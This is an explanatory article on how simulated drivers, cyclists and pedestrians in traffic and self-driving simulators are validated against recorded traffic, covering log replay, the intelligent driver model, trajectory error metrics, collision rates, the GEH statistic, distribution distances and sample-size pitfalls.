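# How simulated road users are validated against recorded traffic

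## What a simulated road user is checked against

A traffic simulator is a program that moves vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians over a digital map in small time steps. Traffic engineers use simulators to estimate how an extra lane or a retimed signal would affect delays. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III* (2019) calls this microsimulation, because the program follows each vehicle individually at intervals of a second or less. Developers of self-driving cars test their driving software by running it many times on simulated streets and counting the crashes. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is cheap and fast, and that it reduces the need to try risky software on real roads.

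A simulated agent is a driver, cyclist or pedestrian whose motion a model generates. If the agents behave unlike people, the crash count is unreliable, and the driving software being tested can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. Researchers therefore compare the agents with recordings of real traffic. This comparison is difficult because new driving software will take the agents into situations nobody recorded.

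### Why the other road users have to react

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recording of it. Self-driving vehicles use sensors to record the positions of the road users around them in a log. In log replay, the simulator moves each of those road users along its recorded path, regardless of what the vehicle under test does. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe in *ReactSim-Bench* that replay is as close to real driving as a simulator can get if the vehicle under test exactly repeats what the recording vehicle did.

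Replay becomes unrealistic when the tested vehicle departs from its recorded behavior. In the standard example, which Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) give in *SimNet*, the tested vehicle brakes slightly, the replayed car behind it keeps coming, and the simulator registers a rear collision that a human driver would have avoided. They call the gap between the vehicle's recorded and simulated positions simulation drift, and it tends to grow during the run. Montali and colleagues conclude that replayed agents are much more aggressive than real people, since nothing makes them leave their path. To build their test scenes, Zhang and colleagues gave the recording vehicle a new trajectory in 2,636 scenes and replayed everyone else. At least one other road user collided with it in 83.46% of those scenes. The researchers had picked trajectories that would conflict with the recorded traffic, so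 the figure doesn't estimate how often replay fails in ordinary use.

Replay is still used, sometimes by choice. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a planner (the part of the software that decides where to drive) trained entirely in replayed traffic. The training reward uses the recorded human drive as its reference, which would lose its meaning if the surrounding drivers responded to the planner's deviations from it. This is a sensible reason to train with replay, but it doesn't make replayed traffic a fair test.

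The usual rule-based comparison is the intelligent driver model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to study motorway jams. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^* = s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

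The car accelerates at up to $a$ towards its desired speed $v_0$ and brakes as the gap shrinks towards the desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap depends on a standstill distance $s_0$, a time headway $T$ and a comfortable braking rate $b$.

The squared braking term grows so steeply that cars following one another in a lane do not crash. It also makes them give room to every car that cuts in, and Montali and colleagues call such agents "overly accommodating". But an IDM car responds only to the vehicle in front of it, and *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that at junctions, where the conflict comes from the side, IDM cars often behave uncooperatively and produce unsafe encounters. The IDM also covers only vehicles. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark for driving software, in which cars can follow the IDM while pedestrians and cyclists still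 replay the log, on the grounds that their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

Learned agents are meant to improve on both replay and rules. They are neural networks trained on traffic logs, and they choose each move in response to what other road users have done. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) finds that mainstream simulators still rely mostly on replay or rules, although several newer research tools accept learned agents.

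### What a log contains

Much of this research uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the self-driving company Waymo released in 2021. According to *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), the log gives a box for every tracked road user ten times a second, with position, heading, length, width, height and velocity. A flag marks the steps at which the sensors had no valid view. The map holds lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, stop signs and crosswalks, and the log adds the state of the traffic signals. For simulation, each scene lasts 9.1 seconds. The model receives the first 1.1 seconds (11 observations) and has to produce the next eight seconds (80 steps).

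Ettinger and colleagues chose these scenes by searching a far larger body of recordings for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, close passes and hard accelerations, because most traffic consists of cars going straight at constant speed. An agent that matches the dataset perfectly therefore matches a selection of the more eventful moments in six US cities, not a random sample of driving.

Software, rather than people, drew the boxes. It detects objects in each laser scan, links the detections into tracks, and then refines each track using all of its frames, including later ones. Ettinger and colleagues checked the boxes on five recordings that several people had labelled independently, and found errors about as large as the differences between human labellers. This suggests that the recorded positions of cars are reliable, but it is weaker evidence about how the cars moved, since smoothing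 over past and future frames can erase a brief hesitation or soften a sudden stop.

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, looked for such losses by comparing the dataset with traffic they had filmed from a helicopter around robotaxis in Phoenix. Short headways and abrupt braking were under-represented in the Waymo data. They list several differences that confound the comparison. The film was shot in one area in 2023, the Waymo driving took place in several cities before 2021, and the robotaxi software had changed in between. They also compared human drivers in the Waymo data with those in an older camera study of three US intersections. When a queue started moving, the second car followed the first after an average of 2.89 seconds in the Waymo data and 2.31 seconds in the camera study. Some of that difference may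 come from the intersections, but an agent that learned its timing from the Waymo data would also start slowly.

Traffic signals are the weakest part of the record. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 71.7% of signal states in the raw data are unknown or missing. Some of the recorded states are also wrong. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) shows several waiting cars setting off and crossing the stop line while the recorded signal is red. An agent that stopped there would probably be behaving correctly, even though it would not match the log.

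### Running a model from a log

A model takes the map and the recorded history, produces each agent's next position, adds these positions to its input and repeats the process. One simulated future produced this way is called a rollout. Learned models usually sample moves from a probability distribution, so rollouts from the same start can differ.

A simulation runs in closed loop when each step depends on what the agents have already done in the simulation. In open loop, the model commits to all eight seconds at the outset and never looks again. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), the public benchmark that Montali and colleagues introduced, accepts only closed-loop models that split into two parts:

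$$p(s_{1:T}\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi\!\left(s_t^{\text{tested}}\mid s_{<t},c\right)\,q\!\left(s_t^{\text{others}}\mid s_{<t},c\right)$$

Here $c$ is the map and recorded history, $s_{<t}$ is everything simulated before step $t$, $\pi$ drives the vehicle under test and $q$ drives everyone else. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge page, $\pi$ and $q$ are separate so that a developer should in principle be able to swap in a new release of the driving software without changing $q$. The equation ensures that the other agents receive the vehicle's movements as input, but it does not ensure that they respond as people would.

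A simulation can also be called "closed loop" when the planner updates its steering at every step but all the traffic around it is a replay. For any closed-loop result, it is therefore worth checking whether the planner, the surrounding traffic or both could react.

Traffic engineering adds the terms calibration and validation. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) defines calibration, in *13.5.1 Overview*, as adjusting a model's parameters to make its results more accurate, for instance until simulated congestion forms and clears when the real congestion did. TxDOT's *13.5 Calibration* uses validation to mean comparing the calibrated model with data that were not used to adjust it. For a learned agent, training takes the place of calibration and adjusts vastly more parameters, and validation uses logs that the developers held back. Those logs commonly come from the same fleet, cities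 and labelling software as the training data. Testing against them can show that a model has memorised its examples, but is a poor way to detect whether it has learned driving habits particular to those cities or errors made by that software.

### One recorded future per scene

When a driver is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic and the next car is five seconds away, some people would go and some would wait, and the same person might do either on different days. The log records only what happened on one occasion. If the driver waited, a model that gives a 70% chance of turning and a 30% chance of waiting may still describe such drivers exactly, but we can't tell from this scene alone.

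Waymo points out that "we only ever record one future for each history". Developers can rerun the simulator from the same start many times, but they can't rerun the real traffic. If a tester measures how far each rollout strays from the recorded path, a turn that a human driver might well have made counts as an error if the recorded driver didn't make it. Bergamini and colleagues list log replay with zero displacement error at every time horizon, because it copies the recorded paths, and with zero reactivity, because a replayed car drives straight into a stationary one placed in its way. WOSAC instead scores how probable the recorded future is under 32 rollouts, which at least does not penalize a model for producing alternatives.

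Many scenes give more information than one. If the model assigns a 70% chance of turning in each of 1,000 scenes, about 700 of the recorded drivers should have turned. But about 700 would also have turned if half were certain to turn and the other half had a 40% chance. A total near 700 therefore supports the model's average probability but doesn't show whether its probability for any particular scene is right.

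### Three claims about realism

Rahmani and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed meaning for "realistic simulation". Some researchers want simulations to match the statistics of real traffic, some want simulated road users to react plausibly to whatever the tested vehicle does, and some want to reproduce the log itself or the mental processes behind it. When judging evidence, it helps to separate three claims, each stronger than the last. All three apply to the driver waiting to turn.

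The weakest claim is that the agent matches the pooled distribution of some quantity, meaning its spread over all scenes together, regardless of which scene each value came from. For example, simulated drivers might turn as often as real ones and pull away at the same range of speeds. A tester can check this claim directly by comparing the simulation with the logs, within the limits of how the logged data were selected and measured.

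An agent can match the total number of turns real drivers make and still turn at the wrong times. Suppose there are 1,000 scenes, half with the oncoming car three seconds away and half with it seven seconds away. Real drivers turn in 10% of the short gaps and 90% of the long ones, for a total of 500 turns. An agent that turns at random half the time also makes about 500 turns, but about 250 of them are in front of a car three seconds away, compared with 50 for real drivers.

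Sorting the scenes by gap exposes the coin-tosser at once, and this leads to a stronger claim: that the agent matches the conditional distribution, the spread of behaviour given one particular scene and history. An agent that gets every scene right also gets the pooled figures right, since

$$p(\text{turn})=\sum_{x} p(\text{turn}\mid x)\,p(x)$$

where $x$ runs over the scenes. The coin-tosser shows that the reverse does not hold. Logs bear on the conditional claim only partly. Sorting by gap leaves 500 scenes in each group, but the driver's decision also depends on the oncoming car's speed, a pedestrian on the crosswalk and the queue behind. Each added feature shrinks the groups, until every group is a single scene with a single recorded future. Before that point the tester has to stop sorting and assume that the remaining scenes are alike in whatever matters.

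The strongest claim is that the agent responds to interventions as a person would. An intervention is a deliberate change to one road user's action, made to see how the others respond. For example, if the oncoming car is made to slow down, the waiting agent should turn as often as a human driver would. Logs contain plenty of oncoming cars that slowed, but they don't settle this claim, because the waiting driver may have been responding to whatever made the car slow down.

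Suppose 80% of the oncoming cars that slow do so because the light has turned yellow, and the rest slow on green. Waiting drivers turn in front of a slowing car 90% of the time on yellow and 40% of the time on green, so the recorded rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. An agent that learns from a log without signal states, which is common in the Waymo data, will reproduce that 80% and match everything the log can show about slowing cars. If a self-driving car under test then slows on green out of caution, the agent will turn in front of it 80% of the time, while people would do so 40% of the time. In the notation of causal inference, the agent has learned $P(\text{turn}\mid\text{slows})$, but the test requires $P(\text{turn}\mid do(\text{slows}))$, where *do* means that someone made the car slow regardless of the circumstances.

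*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses an unprotected left turn to distinguish prediction from intervention. Whether the turning driver waits, creeps forward or accelerates changes what the other drivers do next, but the data contain only the outcome of the action the driver took. A model that takes an action as input will always output some response to it, but this does not show that real drivers would respond that way.

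Logs therefore support the intervention claim only indirectly, and only where they record what made the oncoming driver slow and include enough comparable drivers who slowed without that cause. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Ma and colleagues look to controlled and natural experiments, and Rahmani and colleagues suggest using automated vehicles on real roads to test human responses deliberately. A counterfactual claim about what this same driver would have done in this recorded event had the other car slowed requires still more evidence. Safety testing depends on the intervention claim because every new release of driving software acts differently from the vehicle that recorded the log, and each difference is an intervention on everyone around it.

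## Trajectory errors and summary statistics

The most direct comparison with a log measures how far a simulated road user is from the real one at the same moment. Let $x_t$ be the recorded position at step $t$ and $\hat x_t$ the simulated one, over $T$ steps. Researchers summarise the distances in three ways:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat x_t-x_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat x_T-x_T\rVert,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat x_t-x_t\rVert^{2}}$$

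The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the simulated and recorded positions over the run, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared distance, which gives large errors more weight. If a simulated car is 1, 1, 1 and 5 metres off at four successive steps, its ADE is 2 m, its FDE is 5 m and its RMSE is about 2.6 m.

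These errors take little computation and are widely used. Montali and colleagues list 13 earlier ways of evaluating simulated agents, nine of which include ADE or its best-of-k version.

An error of a given size can be harmless or fatal, though. A car that pulls away from a traffic light one second late and then drives at 10 m/s stays 10 m behind its recorded position, which hardly matters on an empty road. A car that drifts 2 m sideways may be in the oncoming lane, yet its ADE is about a fifth of the late car's.

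### How a perfect model can lose

Suppose a road forks around a traffic island, and half of all drivers go left and half go right. A few seconds later, each driver is 10 m to one side of the line straight ahead. One model always drives straight ahead into the island. Another goes left or right with equal probability, matching the split among real drivers.

The straight-on model is always 10 m from the recorded position. The random model is in the right place half the time and 20 m off the other half, so its expected FDE is also 10 m. Their RMSEs at the final step differ because the errors are squared. The straight-on model has an RMSE of 10 m, and the random model has $\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot 0^2+\tfrac12\cdot 20^2}\approx 14.1$ m. RMSE therefore ranks the straight-on model as better, even though it hits the island.

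The same thing happens with any spread of behaviour. Let $X$ be the real driver's final position, $\mu$ its mean, $\sigma^2$ the expected squared distance from that mean, and $Y$ an independent draw from the same distribution as $X$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \mu-X\rVert^2=\sigma^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-X\rVert^2=2\sigma^2 .$$

A model that perfectly reproduces the variation in human driving has an RMSE $\sqrt2$ times as large as a model that always predicts the average position, even if no driver ever goes there.

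Measured by plain distance, the average position can at best tie with a random choice between two equally likely options, but with three options it can have a lower error. Suppose drivers at a junction end up 10 m to the left, 10 m ahead or 10 m to the right with equal chance. A simulated car that stops in the middle has an expected FDE of 10 m, while one that chooses among the exits as people do has 10.7 m.

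### Best of k

The usual repair is to run the model $k$ times from the same start and score only the rollout closest to the log:

$$\text{minADE}_k=\min_{i\in\{1,\dots,k\}}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat x^{(i)}_t-x_t\rVert$$

At the fork, the random model misses the recorded branch in all $k$ rollouts with probability $2^{-k}$. The expected final error of its best rollout is therefore $20\times 2^{-k}$ m, or about 0.3 m for six rollouts. The straight-on model's final error is 10 m for any number of rollouts.

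Scores for different values of $k$ are not comparable, since extra attempts can only lower the minimum. Forecasting competitions commonly use $k = 1$ and $k = 6$ (Yao, 2026, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*), while WOSAC collects 32 attempts.

The 2023 WOSAC results show how much the choice of error measure matters. The table lists six of the models that Montali and colleagues compared. The last column is the benchmark's main score, which rises with the probability of the recorded future under a model's rollouts.

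| Model | ADE (m) | minADE (m) | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTE | 3.86 | 1.67 | 0.645 |
| MVTA | 3.93 | 1.87 | 0.636 |
| MTR+++ | 2.13 | 1.68 | 0.608 |
| Wayformer, one future repeated 32 times | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.575 |
| Joint-Multipath++ | 5.29 | 2.05 | 0.533 |
| CAD | 3.33 | 2.31 | 0.531 |

MVTE had the highest likelihood score, but its ADE was 80% higher than MTR+++'s. Wayformer, which here repeats its single most probable future, ranked second on ADE and last on minADE. Across the submissions, Montali and colleagues found that models with a lower minADE tended to have a higher likelihood score, although the two rankings did not match exactly. They found no such trend for ADE.

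This is a good reason to prefer minADE to ADE for agents that are meant to vary. It is weaker evidence that minADE measures realism, because minADE and the likelihood score both reward a model for covering the same recorded future.

### What the best rollout hides

minADE ignores the other $k-1$ rollouts. At the fork, a model that went left once, right once and into the island 30 times would have a minADE of zero. A developer who used it to test driving software would see absurd traffic in almost every run.

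In the WOSAC results, Joint-Multipath++'s best rollouts were closer to the log than the repeated Wayformer future, with a minADE of 2.05 m against 2.50 m. But its rollouts as a whole matched the recorded absence of crashes less well, scoring 0.567 against Wayformer's 0.870 on the collision part of the likelihood score. It also did worse on leaving the road.

Wrong proportions are also hard to detect. Suppose only 10% of a model's rollouts go left at the fork, while half of real drivers do. The probability that at least one of 32 rollouts goes left is about 97%. The expected final error of the best rollout is then about a third of a metre, which a tester would probably take for a good result. But an estimate from this model of how often a self-driving car will meet a left-turning driver would be five times too low.

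With several road users, it also matters who picks the best rollout. Yao explains that ordinary minADE selects the best path for each road user separately, while a scene-level version, minSADE, selects one rollout for everybody:

$$\text{minSADE}_k=\min_{i\in\{1,\dots,k\}}\ \frac{1}{AT}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat x^{(i)}_{a,t}-x_{a,t}\rVert$$

Here $a$ runs over the $A$ road users in the scene. Suppose two drivers meet at a gap wide enough for one car. In the log, the first goes and the second waits. A model produces one rollout in which both go and crash, and another in which both wait forever. Ordinary minADE is zero, because it takes the first driver from the crash and the second from the standoff. The scene-level version uses the same rollout for both drivers, so its error is above zero, since one driver does the wrong thing in each rollout. The scene-level version is clearly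 preferable for simulated traffic, where the aim is to reproduce how road users interact.

Trajectory errors are measured against a recording, so they apply only to the situation that was logged. Once the vehicle under test departs from the log, an agent that reacts realistically accumulates error, while log replay stays at zero. A low displacement error can be evidence that a model predicts ordinary continuations of recorded scenes well, but it is almost no evidence that an agent will respond properly to a vehicle that behaves differently from the one in the recording.

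### Speeds, collisions and departures from the road

Summary statistics avoid the problem of the single recorded path because they don't require any simulated driver to be in a particular place. A tester computes the same statistic for the simulation and the recorded traffic, then compares the two values.

Mean speed is the simplest summary statistic. If real and simulated cars on a street both average 10 m/s, the simulated traffic is at least not systematically too fast or too slow. But the mean is 10 m/s whether every car drives at that speed or half drive at 5 and half at 15, and the second case is far more dangerous.

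Collision and off-road rates look closer to what safety testing needs. Montali and colleagues count an agent as having collided if, at any point in the run, its box overlaps another, and as off-road if it crosses the road edge. Some reports divide by the number of scenes and others by the number of vehicles. If 100 scenes contain 20 vehicles each, and two vehicles crash in each of ten scenes, the collision rate is 10% per scene and 1% per vehicle.

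If every agent stays where it was when the simulation began, agents that started apart will never collide, and cars that started on the road will never leave it. Montali and colleagues conclude that collision rate alone cannot measure realism. Reporting mean speed or distance travelled alongside it would reveal stationary traffic, but agents that crawl or yield to everybody could still combine few collisions with some progress.

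Real drivers sometimes crash, so a collision rate of zero is also the wrong target. Two of the 2023 WOSAC entries were built to avoid collisions. CAD generated a new future for the whole scene whenever it found agents colliding, up to a maximum number of tries, and MTR+++ searched for combinations of paths that did not touch. Montali and colleagues object that this removes rare but real behaviour, such as distracted driving. They also point out that a filter like CAD's can delete crashes that the self-driving vehicle caused. A developer would then credit the driving software for the low crash count.

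The proper reference for a simulated collision rate is the recorded rate, but short logs contain too few collisions to estimate it well. A high simulated rate is good evidence that something is wrong with the agents, while a low rate is much weaker evidence that they are realistic.

### Traffic volumes and the GEH statistic

Traffic engineers have long compared simulated and counted vehicles per hour. Their usual measure is the GEH statistic, named after Geoffrey E. Havers:

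$$\text{GEH}=\sqrt{\frac{2(M-C)^2}{M+C}}$$

The GEH statistic, $\sqrt{2(M-C)^2/(M+C)}$, compares the simulated hourly volume $M$ with the counted volume $C$. Engineers usually regard a value below 5 as a good match. If a counter registers 1,000 vehicles in an hour and the simulator produces 1,100, the GEH is $\sqrt{2\times 100^2/2100}\approx 3.1$, which passes. The same excess of 100 vehicles on a side street with a count of 100 gives 8.2, which fails.

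The GEH formula is a compromise between absolute and relative error. With a threshold of 5, a 10% excess passes at 100 vehicles an hour (GEH 1.0) and fails at 4,000 (6.2). The threshold makes sense only for hourly volumes, because the GEH also depends on the length of the count. Entering quarter-hour volumes of 250 and 275 instead of the hourly 1,000 and 1,100 halves the GEH to 1.5.

A good GEH shows that about the right number of vehicles passed a point, but it does not measure how close they came to one another or who gave way. It can be even weaker evidence when users enter the traffic volumes directly, as simulators often allow. If the road has room for all the vehicles, the output volume is then almost certain to match the input. Konrad, Dabiri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cycling safety assessment in microscopic traffic simulation* that such quantities are model inputs, and that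 setting them to field values is not calibration in the proper sense.

Konrad and colleagues reviewed 42 simulation studies of cycling safety. Only six calibrated their models against safety measures, and only three validated them on safety with new input data. Many of the others either skipped calibration or relied on figures such as travel times, queue lengths and volumes. This is risky because a model can match such figures and still misrepresent the behaviour that creates danger. In one case from the review, a model of cyclists overtaking on a busy road in China produced realistic travel times but too few overtakings.

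The gap widens when the simulated road differs from the recorded one. In another reviewed study, researchers compared simulated and recorded queue lengths at an existing junction, then used the model to predict the safety of redesigned layouts. Konrad and colleagues object that this comparison provides no evidence that the model's predictions for the new layouts are accurate. Matching queue lengths doesn't establish how cyclists choose their paths, which a redesign changes.

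### Cyclists and pedestrians in shared space

Cyclists and pedestrians in a shared space have no lanes separating them, so a model has to reproduce their paths and how they adjust to each other at the same time. In *Markov-game modeling of cyclist-pedestrian interactions in shared spaces* (2021), Alsaleh and Sayed used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from recorded movement. A reward function is a formula for what the road users seem to be trying to achieve. During training, a second network learns to distinguish simulated movement from recorded movement, and the model improves until the two are hard to tell apart. The reward function can then be used to control simulated agents.

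Mah'd Alsaleh's thesis, *Development of a multi-agent based simulation model for cyclist-pedestrian interactions* (2021), compared two kinds of model with recorded behaviour, using trajectories that computer vision software had extracted from video of three shared spaces in Vancouver and New York. A single-agent model treats the other person as part of the surroundings, whereas a multi-agent model has both people decide at the same time, each taking the other into account. The multi-agent model predicted the road users' behaviour, including their evasive actions, significantly more accurately.

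Comparing evasive actions improves on measuring path error alone. A cyclist who brakes and one who swerves may end up within a metre of each other, yet a pedestrian would experience them very differently. However, the result only compares models, so it supports modelling both people together but does not show whether the better model is good enough for safety testing.

Later work applies the approach to other encounters. *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses* uses multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to model motorcyclists. *How do active road users act around autonomous vehicles?* uses 1,492 hours of recorded trips by automated vehicles in the United States to model the pedestrians and cyclists those vehicles met. These recordings are closer to the intended use than film of people meeting only one another, because they show how people respond to driving software.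 However, they cover only the software of that time, and people may respond to a new release in ways that the data do not contain.

The most recent models simulate cars instead of cyclists. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) notes that purely data-driven networks can score well on RMSE and still be hard to interpret, which is a drawback in safety-critical work. In a thesis at Leeds, Wang (2026) trained simulated pedestrians and vehicles together, with limits on what they can perceive and how they can move. The agents reproduced yielding and smooth, human-like speed adjustments, and their interactions closely resembled those in a naturalistic dataset. If simulated pedestrians slow down for the right reason, they may also do so in front of an unfamiliar vehicle, but displacement error doesn't show whether the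 reason is right.

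## Statistical comparison of pooled simulated and recorded data

Simulated and recorded traffic can have the same mean speed even when the driving is very different, so testers often compare the full distributions of pooled speeds. They use a two-sample test to check whether the recorded and simulated speeds could have come from the same distribution. The tester chooses a measure of the difference between the samples and calculates the values it would take by chance if the distributions were identical. If the observed value is larger than 95% of these, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

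### Measures for a single quantity

Let $F(x)$ be the share of recorded speeds at or below $x$, and $G(x)$ the same share for the simulation. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between them:

$$D=\sup_x |F(x)-G(x)|,\qquad W=\int |F(x)-G(x)|\,dx$$

*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) defines the KS statistic and the Wasserstein distance in the same way. Each is the largest difference between a function's averages over the two distributions, among all functions in a given family. The KS statistic uses yes-or-no functions such as "is the speed at most 12 m/s?", and the Wasserstein distance uses all functions that change by no more than $x$ does.

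The KS statistic does not measure how far values have moved. If 1% of simulated cars drive at 50 m/s where real ones drive at 15 m/s, the statistic is at most 0.01, and the same limit applies if they drive at 16 m/s. The Wasserstein distance is 0.35 m/s in the first case and 0.01 m/s in the second. But it would also be 0.35 m/s if every simulated car drove 0.35 m/s too fast, which would hardly matter.

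For other measures, the tester first sorts the values into bins. Let $p_i$ be the share of recorded values in bin $i$, $q_i$ the simulated share, and $M$ the average of the two distributions. Then

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad D_{JS}=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\|M)},\qquad H=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the Jensen-Shannon distance (its square is the Jensen-Shannon divergence) and the Hellinger distance.

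These measures react strongly when a rare behaviour is missing. Suppose 2% of real drivers tailgate and no simulated driver does. Compare this with a common behaviour, such as driving in the right-hand lane, that 50% of real drivers and 48% of simulated ones show. Both differ by two percentage points:

| Measure | Tailgating: 2% real, 0% simulated | Right-hand lane: 50% real, 48% simulated |
|---|---|---|
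| KS statistic | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence | infinite | 0.0008 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.084 | 0.014 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.100 | 0.014 |

The KL divergence is infinite because real drivers do something that has zero probability in the model. It would be 0.02 if the two distributions were swapped. The other two binned measures are symmetric and always finite, which makes them easier to report.

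Binning can also hide errors. *REARL* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts motorway speeds into eight bins, each 3.375 m/s wide, so cars can drive a few metres per second too fast and stay in the same bin. The binned measures also ignore the order of the bins, so moving every car to the next bin up changes the score as much as moving every car to a distant empty one. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* reviews ten measures of the difference between probability distributions and the bounds between them, and recommends knowing the others even after choosing one. For traffic, a sensible pair would be the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far speeds are off, and the Hellinger distance, which reflects missing behaviour.

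### Measures for several quantities at once

The energy distance extends the comparison to lists of numbers, such as a car's speed, acceleration and distance to its neighbour. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent recorded values, and $Y$ and $Y'$ independent simulated ones:

$$\mathcal{E}=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

If the simulation matches the log, a simulated and a recorded value are on average as far apart as two recorded values, so the terms cancel to zero. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) notes that the result is zero only if the distributions are equal.

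The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distance with a similarity function $k$, called a kernel:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

A Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the kernel is very wide, all driving looks alike, and if it is very narrow, every trajectory looks unique. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) follows the common rule of setting the width to the median distance between pairs of observations. With a linear kernel, the MMD compares only the means, so a model with the right average and the wrong spread would score zero. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) puts the energy distance and the MMD in a single framework, and Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families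 of Nonparametric Tests*, connect both to the Wasserstein distance and the KS statistic. Because these measures are related, agreement among several of them is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent measures would be.

The Fréchet distance uses only the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each sample:

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right)$$

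Researchers usually apply the Fréchet distance to learned features, the numbers a trained neural network computes from each trajectory. If half of the real cars drive at 5 m/s and half at 15 m/s, and the simulated speeds follow a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 5, the Fréchet distance between the speeds is zero. Learned features may separate these two cases, but only if training led the network to represent the difference.

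A classifier can also serve as a two-sample test. The tester mixes recorded and simulated trajectories, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are identical, the expected accuracy is 50%. On 1,000 independent held-out trajectories, half of each kind, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) recommends the method for models that can generate samples but have intractable likelihoods. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), its drawbacks are that the training data can't be used for the test itself, and that accuracy is a coarse measure, which makes real differences harder to detect.

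Montali and colleagues explain that the estimated size of a car's bounding box changes from frame to frame in the Waymo recordings but stays fixed in WOSAC simulations. A classifier given box sizes could therefore separate the two almost perfectly without learning anything about driving. A tester should remove such artifacts first and, if the classifier still succeeds, find out which features it relies on.

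### Sample size

With $n$ recorded and $m$ simulated values, all independent, the KS test rejects at the 5% level when $D$ exceeds about

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

With 200 simulated and 200 recorded values, the threshold for $D$ is 0.136. With 100,000 of each, it is 0.006. A model with $D=0.02$ therefore passes with the smaller samples and fails with the larger ones, although it drives the same way in both cases. It starts to fail at about 9,250 values per sample.

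Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that a model may pass a significance test only because the sample was too small to reveal a difference, and that with enough data every model fails, because no model is exactly right. A statement that simulated speeds "did not differ significantly" from recorded ones is therefore nearly meaningless without the sample size.

The sample size is also easy to overstate. Suppose a tester has 200 recorded and 200 simulated trajectories, each lasting 80 frames, and enters every frame as a separate speed. The software then sees 16,000 values per sample and sets the threshold at 0.015, so a difference of 0.02 counts as significant. But a car doing 14 m/s in one frame will be doing almost exactly that a tenth of a second later. For an average or a proportion, $N$ trajectories of $k$ frames are worth roughly

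$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent values, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two frames of the same trajectory. With $\rho=0.9$, the 16,000 frames are worth about 222 values, and the threshold returns to about 0.13.

Trajectories depend on one another too. Cars in the same scene share a traffic light and a queue, and 32 rollouts from one start share the same history. Scenes can also overlap. Montali and colleagues count 576,012 scenes of 9.1 seconds in the Waymo dataset, cut from 103,354 segments of 20 seconds. Each segment contains 5.6 scenes on average, so a typical moment of driving appears in two or three of them.

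### Resampling by scene

The usual remedy is to resample whole scenes instead of frames. The tester draws scenes at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, and keeps all the road users, frames and rollouts in each. The tester then computes the distance between simulated and recorded values for this sample, repeats the procedure perhaps a thousand times, and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty. For the Waymo data, the tester should draw 20-second segments because of the overlap.

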